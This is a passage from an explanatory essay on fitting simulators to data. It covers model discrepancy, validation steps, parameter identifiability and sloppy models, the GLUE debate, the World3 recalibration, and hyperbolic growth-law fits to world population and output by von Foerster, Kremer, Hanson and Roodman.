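where δ is the discrepancy, the gap that would remain at the best parameter values. They give δ a Gaussian process prior, so it can be any reasonably smooth curve, and the fit estimates it together with θ. The model-error variance in history matching is a simpler version that specifies the size of the gap but not its shape over time. Ward and colleagues' error model applies the same idea to summaries.

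However, changing δ can have the same effect on the predictions as changing the parameters. Suppose θ and δ are single numbers, both with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a very precise measurement shows that they add up to 2. The posterior mean for θ is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Measuring the sum a thousand more times would not change this. If the analyst has good reason to believe that δ is small and gives it a prior standard deviation of 0.1, that knowledge alone moves θ's posterior mean to 1.98 and reduces its posterior standard deviation to 0.1.

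Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan demonstrated the problem in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014) with an imaginary machine. Its simulator makes work done proportional to effort, but the real machine also loses some work to friction. Ignoring this discrepancy gave a confident but wrong estimate of the machine's efficiency. Adding a vague Gaussian process for δ gave good predictions within the range of the data but still did not recover the efficiency. They recovered it only after putting realistic knowledge about the discrepancy into its prior. They also gave theoretical reasons to expect the same in other models.

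The growth example has the same ambiguity. With B = 0 and s = 0.0139, log output in year 50 should be 0.69, but the record shows 0.58. One explanation is that B is 0.5, which fits almost exactly with δ = 0. Another is that growth is constant and δ dips to −0.12 in mid-century, perhaps because of a war that the simulator leaves out. The two explanations fit the record equally well, but the noise-free forecast for year 150 is again about 16 under the first and, if δ returns to zero, about 8 under the second. If δ is unconstrained, the forecast could take any value. Making δ more flexible would only widen the range of forecasts, so the analyst needs evidence about the war or the causes of growth to choose between the explanations.

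### The order of the tests

Deistler and colleagues place validation before any interpretation of the posterior. The order of the checks also matters, because a failed comparison with real data is hard to interpret until the analyst has ruled out computational errors.

1. **Recover known parameters.** Simulate a handful of histories at settings that resemble the real record, including at least one with B near 0 and one with B near 1, and fit each of them. This finds gross errors, such as swapped parameters or a posterior that never moves from the prior, before the analyst spends time on larger tests.

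2. **Measure ranks and coverage.** Fit several hundred histories drawn from the prior. Plot the ranks, including those of a quantity that depends on the data, and compare coverage with the stated level at 50, 80 and 90 percent. Then repeat the coverage test on histories close to the real one. If the intervals are too narrow, run more simulations or use an ensemble, and test again before going on.

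3. **Compare the simulator with the record.** First check whether the recorded summaries lie inside the range of the training simulations. If they do not, a neural posterior is an extrapolation. Then run posterior predictive checks on features chosen in advance. When a check fails, decide whether the missing feature matters for the forecast. If it does, change the simulator, or add a discrepancy term with a prior that reflects real knowledge.

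4. **Forecast later data that the fit did not use.** Fit the simulator to the first part of the record, forecast the rest, and note where the real outcome falls in the forecast distribution. David Roodman's quantile test for world output works on this principle. The analyst should set the later data aside before she chooses the parameters, summaries or model structure, because otherwise they have already influenced the fit.

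The fourth test can have very little power when there is only one history. In the growth example, a constant-growth model fitted to the first fifty years predicts a log output of 1.15 in year 100. The shocks of the second half-century and the uncertainty about s each contribute a standard deviation of 0.14, or 0.20 together. The real value, 1.39, is only 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast. A model with B fixed at 0.5, fitted to the same fifty years, predicts 1.39 almost exactly. Both models pass, so the second half-century of data does not show whether growth accelerates.

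## Why different parameter settings fit equally well

Constant and accelerating growth both pass the last test because the record contains so little information about B. A parameter is identifiable if data of a given kind could determine its value. Sometimes the structure of the model prevents this, and more data of the same kind will not help. In other cases the data are merely too noisy or the record is too short.

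### In principle and in practice

A parameter is structurally unidentifiable if even unlimited data without noise would leave its value open. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, give the example of the model

θ₁ · exp(θ₂ · x + θ₃)

Halving θ₁ and adding 0.69 to θ₃ leaves every output unchanged, so the data can determine only the product θ₁ · exp(θ₃). In other models, only a few values are indistinguishable, such as c = 0.5 and c = 2 in the moving-average process.

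Without noise, the growth simulator has this problem if the record covers only years 0 and 100, because every B has a matching s that brings output to 4 in year 100. Recording output in year 50 as well would solve it, since the matching pairs give 2.00 at B = 0, 1.78 at B = 0.5 and 1.60 at B = 1. Shocks also make B identifiable in principle, because the pairs produce different spreads of final output. With data from thousands of separate centuries, we could tell the pairs apart from final output alone, but we have only one history.

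Practical identifiability is about whether the data at hand determine a parameter precisely enough. It can fail badly where the forecast depends on it most. If growth is now g, the noise-free growth simulator reaches infinite output after

1 / (B · g) years

At g = 3 percent, that is 667 years for B = 0.05, 67 years for B = 0.5 and 33 years for B = 1. Suppose an analyst tries to distinguish the first two from ten years of annual growth figures. Over the decade, growth rises from 3 to about 3.5 percent if B is 0.5, and to about 3.05 percent if B is 0.05. The two trends differ by about 0.05 percentage points a year. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, the standard error of a fitted trend is

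1.5 / √82.5 = 0.165 points a year

where 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the ten years from their midpoint. The difference is less than a third of a standard error, so a decade of data cannot tell an explosion in 67 years from one in 667. The gap would reach two standard errors after about 28 years, when the economy with B = 0.5 would already be growing at more than 5 percent a year.

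### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix measures how much the data reveal about each combination of parameters. When the noise is normal and has the same variance σ² for every observation, it is

I = Dᵀ D / σ²

where D holds the derivatives of the expected data with respect to the parameters. Its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates, as in simulated moments with an unlimited number of runs.

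Take the two half-century growth rates as the data, with s in percentage points, and evaluate the matrix at B = 0 and s = 1.39. Raising s by one point raises both rates by one point. Per unit of B, the first rate rises by 0.48 points and the second by 1.44, because the economy is larger in the second half. The variance of each rate is 0.08, so

I = [25, 24; 24, 29]

with a semicolon between the rows. (This treats the noise as equally large at every setting, which is a simplification.)

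The eigenvectors of this matrix are the independent directions in parameter space, and the standard deviation of the estimate along each is one over the square root of its eigenvalue. The larger eigenvalue, 51, is for the direction in which s and B rise together. This direction is called stiff because a small move along it changes the growth rates a lot, so the standard deviation is only 0.14. The smaller eigenvalue, 2.8, is for the direction in which B rises while s falls. Moving along it hardly changes total growth, and the standard deviation is 0.59. For B alone, the standard deviation is 0.41. If total growth were the only data, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero.

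The calculation needs only a few simulator runs per parameter, but it describes only the region around one parameter setting. Preston and colleagues illustrate this with the function 1 + 1/θ, whose value determines θ well when θ is small but hardly at all when θ is large. The eigenvalues also depend on the parameters' units, so expressing a parameter as a fraction instead of a percentage would change them. Many analysts avoid this by using the logarithms of the parameters, but that doesn't work for a parameter that can be zero, like B, because zero has no logarithm.

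### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood also works far from the best fit. The analyst fixes B at one value, finds the s that fits best, records the log-likelihood, and repeats this for other values of B:

PL(B) = maximum over s of log p(x | s, B)

The 95 percent interval for B contains every value where the profile is within 1.92 (half the chi-square threshold of 3.84) of its highest point. A completely flat profile is a sign of structural unidentifiability. *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning* adds that a profile that stays flat on one side of the estimate indicates practical unidentifiability. It also notes that profiles usually take less computation than MCMC and lead to similar conclusions.

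If a simulator has no usable likelihood, the analyst can use −Q/2 from simulated moments instead. For the two half-century rates, the profile peaks at B = 0.5. It is only 0.7 lower at B = 0 and 0.4 lower at B = 1, so the interval, roughly −0.3 to 2, includes the whole prior range. *In silico modeling of directed differentiation of induced pluripotent stem cells* counts a parameter as practically identifiable if its interval is finite. B would pass that test, but its interval runs from slowing growth to an explosion within decades, so it is of little use for a forecast.

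### Sloppy models

In large models the eigenvalues often differ by many orders of magnitude. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes in cells, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They computed how much small proportional changes in the parameters altered the simulated concentrations of every molecule.

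In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The least constrained combination of parameters could therefore change over a thousand times as much as the most constrained one for the same effect on the output. The eigenvalues were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear cutoff between important and unimportant combinations. Physicists call such models sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how precisely the parameters could be estimated from an ideal data set, with 100 measurements per parameter and an error of 10 percent in each measurement. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 percent.

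Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, explain the pattern with geometry. Suppose a model is the sum of two decaying exponentials, and the data are measurements at times 1/3, 1 and 3. Each parameter setting predicts three values, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and the points for all the settings form a surface. Fitting the model means finding the point on this surface nearest to the data. The surface has edges because raising a decay rate eventually stops changing the predictions. At a rate of 30, an exponential has already fallen to 0.00005 by the first observation, so raising the rate to 3,000 makes no measurable difference.

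With more parameters, the surface becomes a many-dimensional ribbon, long in one direction and progressively narrower in the others. Transtrum and colleagues found a case in which the thinnest direction was four orders of magnitude smaller than the long ones. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) attributes this shape to predictions that change smoothly over time. A few such predictions nearly determine the rest, leaving little for the remaining parameters to adjust. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) describes how search algorithms tend to run into an edge of the ribbon and drive a parameter to infinity, or to a physically impossible value, before they reach the best fit.

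Economic models show the same pattern. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, studied several DSGE models with 9 to 51 parameters and Mark-0, an agent-based model with 14. All of the models were sloppy. In Mark-0, the parameters had to move about 300 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest to change the output by the same amount. Estimating the sloppiest direction as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data. The paper's simulations ran for 30,000 time steps, far longer than any real economic series.

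The stiff directions in the DSGE models mostly involved the parameters of the random shocks. Those in Mark-0 pointed towards the nearest abrupt change in the economy's behaviour. One step in the stiffest direction took the simulated economy from full employment to persistent unemployment, while a step of the same length in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. Many of these directions combined several parameters, so an analyst who varies one parameter at a time could miss them.

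### Sloppy does not mean unidentifiable

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, dispute the conclusion some researchers drew from these results, that the parameters of sloppy models cannot be estimated. They analysed six biochemical models that met their criterion for sloppiness, which is that the largest eigenvalue is at least about 1,000 times the smallest. All six were structurally identifiable, at least locally, meaning that no nearby parameter setting gives the same output. The paper recommends checking identifiability directly instead of inferring it from sloppiness.

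Sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, but the precision of an estimate depends on their absolute size. Suppose a model with its parameters in logarithms has two eigenvalues, a billion and a thousand. Their ratio is a million, so the model is sloppy, yet the data determine even the less certain combination of parameters to within about 3 percent. A model with eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.05 is not sloppy, but both combinations are uncertain by a factor of more than 20. The growth simulator is closer to the second case. Its eigenvalues differ by a factor of only 18, but B is still too uncertain for a long forecast.

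### Equifinality and the argument over GLUE

Hydrologists met the same problem in models of rivers and catchments. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, define equifinality as the existence of many parameter settings, and many model structures, that reproduce a system's observed behaviour acceptably. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that modellers should take this possibility more seriously. His method, Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), keeps all the acceptable settings:

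1. Draw many settings from wide ranges and run the simulator at each.
2. Score each run by how well it reproduces the record.
3. Discard the runs that score below a chosen threshold.
4. Weight the others by their scores and use them all to forecast.

This resembles rejection ABC, but the score need not come from a probability model. A popular score is the efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the variation in the data. If the squared errors of two runs are 20 and 25 percent of that variation, their efficiencies are 0.80 and 0.75, so the first run gets 1.07 times the weight of the second.

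Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini objected in 2006 that such informal likelihoods are incoherent. The ratio stays at 1.07 whether the record has ten observations or a thousand, so the analyst does not learn from additional data. If she scores the two halves of the record separately and multiplies the results, the ratio becomes 1.14, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. Other critics added that GLUE's intervals are not guaranteed to contain the truth as often as their stated probability implies.

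Beven and colleagues replied that a formal likelihood is only as good as its assumptions about the errors. If the errors are independent and normal with an unknown variance, the likelihood ratio between the two runs is

(0.25 / 0.20)^(n/2)

This is 3 after ten observations and about 70,000 after a hundred. But errors in a river model persist from one day to the next, and some come from faulty rainfall data, so a hundred readings contain much less evidence than the formula implies. The formal method would in effect discard the second run, even though it might forecast better next year. Beven accepts formal likelihoods where their assumptions hold. In a later version of GLUE, the analyst sets limits on the acceptable error of each prediction before running the model, much as in history matching.

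The critics are right that an informal score gives the forecast probabilities no clear meaning, but a badly chosen likelihood produces false certainty, as Beven argues. A discrepancy term that allows errors to persist over time can address both problems, but only if the analyst knows enough about the errors to specify it.

### Good forecasts from uncertain parameters

A model can forecast well even when its parameters are poorly known. One example in Gutenkunst and colleagues' paper is a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted it to 68 data points, but every parameter's 95 percent interval still spanned more than a factor of 50. The model nevertheless gave a narrow forecast of how active one protein would be after an experimenter blocked part of the network. The fit had constrained the stiff parameter combinations, and the forecast depended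 almost entirely on those.

Measuring the parameters one by one would have been less effective. Only 24 of them affected this forecast, and matching the fit's precision would have required measuring each to within 25 percent. Leaving any one of about 18 of these uncertain by a factor of 1,000 made the forecast very uncertain, even with the other 23 measured precisely. Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should focus on the quality of their forecasts rather than on their parameter values.

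*Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) accepts that sloppiness helps prediction but argues that it hinders explanation. If the output hardly depends on most of the parameters, reproducing it is weak evidence that the cell uses the modelled mechanism. This also matters for forecasting when conditions change, because a mechanism that barely affected the old data may become important later. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters with no visible effect in the fitted data can become critical in a forecast.

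The growth simulator shows this within a single record. The table gives noise-free output for three pairs of s and B that all reach 4 in year 100.

| B | Year 75 | Year 110 | Year 120 | Year 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 10 | infinite since year 133 |

For year 110, the forecasts at B = 0 and B = 0.5 differ by about 7 percent, while the shocks accumulated over a decade have a standard deviation of about 6 percent. An analyst who needs only a ten-year forecast can therefore ignore the choice between these two values, but for year 150 one value gives a forecast twice as large as the other.

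She can estimate in advance how much the sloppy direction matters. If a holds the derivatives of a forecast with respect to the parameters, parameter uncertainty gives the forecast a variance of approximately

aᵀ I⁻¹ a

With the matrix for the two half-century rates, the standard deviation of expected log output is 0.20 for year 100 and 0.42 for year 150. The second figure is still too low, because a formula based on derivatives at B = 0 cannot represent an explosion.

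### World3 refitted to fifty years of data

World3 is the simulator used in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of a collapse of industrial society in the twenty-first century. It links population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution. In the book's standard scenario, growth continues until resources become scarce, and then industrial output, food production and population fall.

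Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the 2005 version to about fifty years of data. They selected 35 parameters for possible adjustment and compared the simulation with eight series, including population, industrial output and carbon dioxide concentration. Their algorithm tried a grid of values for one parameter at a time and kept the setting with the lowest weighted error. The total error fell 18 percent, from 0.332 in the standard scenario to 0.272. Industrial output and pollution fitted much better, but food and resources fitted slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled.

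Some of the fitted values are implausible. Fitting raised the delay before persistent pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than 110. It also raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. An optimiser can easily produce such values when several parameters affect the same series, because a wrong value for one can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

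Nebel and colleagues repeated the search from different starting values for the world's initial stock of resources. The search returned to roughly the standard value when it started there or at half that value, but starting at twice the standard value led to a larger stock and a slightly lower total error. A search that changes one parameter at a time makes slow progress when several need to change together, so it may stop well short of the best fit.

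All these fits ended in overshoot and collapse, which Nebel and colleagues regard as evidence that the result is robust. Collapse may be a stiff feature of World3, but the agreement between fits is weak evidence about the real world. The fits share the same equations, and the search was for low error, with no attempt to find acceptable fits that avoid collapse. The data also cover only the period of growth. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's relationships are valid only up to the peak, and that their proxies for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, are the least accurate.

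An earlier comparison, *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), suggests how much the acceptable futures can differ. Herrington compared existing World3 scenarios with data without refitting the model. In one of the two closest scenarios, pollution causes a collapse. In the other, widespread use of new technology lets population level off and delays any steep decline until near 2100.

### Remedies and their price

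More data of the same kind can help if they cover a wider range of conditions. In the growth simulator near B = 0, replacing the two half-century rates with a hundred annual figures only lowers the standard deviation of B from 0.41 to about 0.35. Doubling the annual record to 200 years lowers it to about 0.13, because the economy then spans a much wider range of sizes. Using the longer record requires assuming that the same equation, with the same parameters, held for all 200 years.

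New kinds of data can narrow down the parameters more efficiently. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) fitted two parameters of a model of how zebrafish get their stripes. Comparing the model with patterns from a single experiment at one time could not determine both parameters, but combining four such comparisons did. For a growth model, the equivalent would be data on the causes of growth as well as on output.

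Experiments are even more powerful, though nobody can run them on the whole world economy. For the 48-parameter cell model, other researchers searched 164,000 possible experiments and found five that together should determine every parameter to within 10 percent. White, Tolman and colleagues tested what would happen if the model were slightly wrong in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (2016). They generated artificial results for the five experiments from a more detailed version with 70 parameters, then fitted the original model to them. A correct model would have had a total squared error of about 7,000, but the original model's error never fell below 96,000. The fits still constrained the parameters fairly well, to within about 40 percent, but the forecasts became useless.

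The original model had fitted the earlier data well because the details it left out mattered only in the new experiments. White and colleagues found a similar effect with real data on how cells repair DNA after radiation. When they increased the number of experiments from 19 to 35, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise. New data can thus usefully reveal that a model needs changing, but the analyst may then have to add parameters that she cannot identify either.

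Fixing or merging parameters makes the rest easier to estimate. Merging exactly redundant parameters, such as θ₁ and θ₃ in the first example, does not change the predictions the model can make. White and colleagues also describe removing unimportant parameters one at a time, which reduced the 48-parameter model to an 18-parameter one that still explained the observations. However, a parameter that is unimportant for the past may strongly affect the forecast. Fixing B at 0 in the growth simulator reduces the standard deviation of expected log output in year 150 from 0.42 to 0.30, but only by ruling out acceleration without evidence.

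An informative prior is less drastic than fixing a parameter because it leaves other values possible. It adds information if it rests on separate evidence, such as studies of how research productivity changes. But it does not make the record itself more informative, and people who disagree about the prior will still disagree about the forecast.

If several settings still fit acceptably, the analyst can forecast with all of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues consider a prediction from a single best-fitting setting to be of little value. The resulting forecasts span a wide range, whose width depends on the prior ranges and on what counts as an acceptable fit. The analyst should publish the fitted pairs of s and B, not only a separate range for each parameter.

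## Fitting a random growth model to ten thousand years of world output

Since 1960, researchers have fitted versions of the running example's growth law to estimates of world population and output. The fitted curves tend to reach infinity within a human lifetime of the last observation.

### The curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who can communicate become more productive as their numbers grow, so the growth rate should rise with population. Least squares gave them

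population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

with a typical error of 7 percent. In the notation of the growth simulator, B is 1/0.99, or 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. That was also von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit itself allowed an error of 5.5 years either way.

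For three decades the formula was, if anything, too low. It gives 4.7 billion people for 1987, when there were 5.0 billion, and that year Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The real population fell below the curve around 1993. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion, but the world had 7.6 billion people. When the date arrived, the population was a little over 8 billion. Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

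Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the date. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that a society able to regulate itself would have to change course, and that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. The error range of 5.5 years does not account for the possibility that society adapts, because it describes the scatter of the estimates around the curve, assuming the curve continues to hold.

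### Kremer's regression and Hanson's growth modes

In 1993 Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and gave the law an economic basis. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, while income per person stays near subsistence. To fit the model, Kremer computed the growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates and regressed it on the population at the earlier date, using nonlinear least squares (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). With data up to 1960, the estimate of B was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

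Robin Hanson's economics paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) instead models world output over two million years as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve grows at a constant rate. The fastest is at first too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the whole economy. The best fit with four curves was as follows.

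| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials, because the four of them together have eight parameters and von Foerster's curve has three.

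Hanson suspected that the third curve was there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. He therefore also tried combining the modes two at a time with

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

At a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Three modes were now enough for an error of 1.7 percent. The change to farming was sharp (a = 2.4). The change to industry was so slow (a = 0.094) that the industrial mode, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, would only become the larger one in 2020.

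Each of these modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought this might happen within a century. His method puts all acceleration into the jumps between eras, and he had only three earlier jumps to extrapolate from, one of them from the growth of animal brains.

### Shocks at every moment

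David Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. It models gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. If Y is GWP, its change over an instant dt is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the growth law of the running example. When δ is negative, the second term represents depreciation as skills and knowledge are lost. In the third, dW is a fresh normal shock with variance dt, and σ scales the shocks. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of s · Y^B + δ, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of about σ · Y^(B/2).

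That formula for the shocks looks odd, and Roodman chose it for convenience. With it, the new variable X = Y^(−B) follows

dX = (b · X + c) dt + √(2a · X) dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −δB and c = −sB + σ²B(B+1)/2. William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross later made it a standard model of interest rates. Its solution gives the probability density of X after any length of time, as an infinite sum of gamma densities that a computer can add up. When B is positive, X shrinks as output grows, and an infinite output corresponds to X = 0. The question of whether and when the economy explodes becomes the question of whether and when X hits zero.

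The growth simulator had no usable likelihood once 99 of its 100 years of data were missing, but Roodman's model has one for a gap of any length, because Feller's formula already averages over every path between two dates. He can therefore use ordinary maximum likelihood instead of simulation-based inference.

The drawback of this convenience is that B controls how both growth and the shocks rise with size, so the fit cannot adjust one without the other. Roodman warns that his estimates of the randomness in economic history may be wrong for this reason.

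### What least squares leaves out

Kremer's regression does not need Feller's formula, but its assumptions conflict with one another. Suppose that the rule for five years is

ln y(t+5) − ln y(t) = s · y(t)^B + shock

with s now measured per five years. Applying the rule twice gives the change over ten years:

ln y(t+10) − ln y(t) = s · y(t)^B + s · y(t+5)^B + two shocks

The first shock affects y(t+5), so it also changes growth in the second step. A regression on ten-year data leaves out this effect, because it doubles the starting growth and adds a single error unrelated to the level of output.

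With s = 0.1, B = 1 and a starting output of 1, the regression predicts a ten-year change of 0.2. If the first shock is +0.2 and the second is zero, the true change is 0.435, which is 0.235 above the prediction. If the first shock is −0.2 instead, the true change is −0.01, which is 0.21 below it. Positive shocks compound more than negative ones, so the true distribution has a longer upper tail than the regression assumes. The gaps in the record range from 5,000 years down to nine, and the regression assumes a different process for each gap length.

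Roodman calls least squares "internally inconsistent" because the rules it uses for different time steps conflict. Evenly spaced data do not fix this, since a five-year rule still conflicts with a one-year rule. Statisticians usually use "inconsistent" to mean something else, that estimates fail to converge on the truth. Roodman tested least squares and maximum likelihood on 10,000 artificial histories in which B was 0.552. Least squares overestimated B by only 0.019 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood. The test favours his method because his own model generated the histories.

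### Thirty-six numbers for twelve thousand years

Roodman's preferred record has 36 values of GWP, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, in 1990 dollars. It starts at $1.6 billion, the total for 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

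Maddison has no world income estimates before the year 1, and only a few before 1500. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose with population. Income per person then rises only from $400 to $467 in the first ten thousand years, so almost all of the growth in ancient GWP is growth in estimated population. The several published population series rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they are copied and adjusted from one another.

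Roodman takes the error ranges from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use. He gives each observation the weight 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the error as a fraction.

| Year | Error range | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1.00 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 1.00 |

The database gives no probability that the true values lie inside these ranges. The weights make an ancient figure count for less, but the fit does not model the true value as an unknown with its own distribution, as a full Bayesian fit would.

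### The estimates

Roodman fitted four versions of the record. Two go back to 1 million BCE, using rough population figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Two use annual data after 1950 instead of one value per decade. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last two columns start from GWP in 2019.

| Record | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 10⁻⁶⁹ |
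| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 10⁻⁴³ |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 10⁻¹³⁸ |

He mildly prefers the first row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids assuming that the same law held before people had language. Using one value per decade reduces the influence of booms and slumps, which push B down in annual data, as they did in the growth simulator.

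The explosion date follows from the estimates. In 2019, X was 73,640^(−0.552), or 0.00206 (with GWP in billions). Since c is −0.000072 a year and b is small enough to ignore, X drifts to zero in about 28 years, or by 2047. With the parameters held at their best values, shocks give a 90 percent range from about 2039 to 2059. The standard error of eight years separately measures uncertainty about the median date.

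Switching between annual and decade data moves the median by 26 years, more than three times that standard error. It also changes the estimate of B by 0.12. When an efficient estimate gains extra data, the variance of the change should be about the difference between the old and new variances. For B, that gives a typical change of √(0.049² − 0.042²), or about 0.03, so a change of 0.12 is very unlikely if the equation is right at both time scales.

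Other changes had smaller effects. Roodman multiplied every observation by e^(−h), which cuts the oldest to 37 percent of its value and barely changes the newest. B fell to 0.49 and the median moved to 2050. Raising the values by the same factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median of 2043. Both checks move all the ancient figures in the same direction, so they would not reveal the effect of figures that are too high in one century and too low in the next. Roodman also tried a GWP series by the economist Bradford DeLong. With both series cut off at 2000, switching to DeLong's lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median from 2031 to 2022.

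The same equation fits world population with almost the same B, 0.56, but puts the median explosion in 2175. It does badly on income per person. When Roodman started simulations from the earliest income figures, the median one exploded before 6600 BCE.

### What a chance of 10⁻⁶⁹ measures

Explosion is not inevitable in the equation. If output is small enough, depreciation exceeds reinvestment and the economy withers. The two balance at

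Y = (−δ/s)^(1/B)

which is $69 million in the preferred fit, about a millionth of GWP in 2019 and enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. To avoid an explosion, the world economy would have to shrink to roughly that size through bad luck alone, before growth carried it away. The figure of 10⁻⁶⁹ is the probability of such a run of shocks. The equation contains no other way out. It has no falling birth rates, no exhausted resources and no limit to what technology can do.

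Even as a statement about the equation, the number is very imprecise, because it depends on the depreciation rate, whose standard error is almost four times the estimate. Raising b alone by two standard errors changes the result from 10⁻⁶⁹ to about 10⁻⁴⁷. With no depreciation, it would be zero. In the fit to a million years with annual data, an economy starting from the first observation has a 98 percent chance of never exploding, which would make human history a lucky exception. Roodman suggests either that we could only be here to ask after such luck or that the model is substantially incomplete, and he is certain that it is incomplete.

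For a forecast, the probability that the equation keeps holding matters far more. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that it will, and believes that there will be no explosion if it does not. Her chance of no explosion is

0.9 × 10⁻⁶⁹ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Replacing 10⁻⁶⁹ with one in a million would leave her answer at 10 percent to the nearest thousandth. The 90 percent cannot come from the fit, which is made on the assumption that the equation is correct. Roodman expresses the same reservation about his simulated forecasts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work.

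### Too low for the nineteenth century, too high since

The preferred fit looks very good on two tests, but neither is demanding. Real GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, but the parameters were chosen to make the simulations follow this same record. A likelihood-ratio test rejects growth at a constant average rate over the whole period (χ² = 61.7 with one degree of freedom), but nobody thinks that the world economy has grown at one rate over that time.

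Roodman therefore checked the model one step at a time, computing each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the previous one. If the model is right, these percentiles are spread evenly and each is independent of the last. In the preferred fit they pass the test for an even spread (p = 0.49) but fail the test for independence (p = 0.007). With annual data they fail both.

The growth rates below show the pattern behind these results. The last column is s · Y^B + δ at the start of each period, calculated from the preferred estimates.

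| Period | Actual growth a year | Growth in the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Growth was faster than the equation predicted through the industrial revolution and the post-war boom. Since 1960, the observations have fallen steadily lower in their predicted ranges, because the equation's predicted growth rate nearly tripled between 1960 and 2010 while the actual rate fell.

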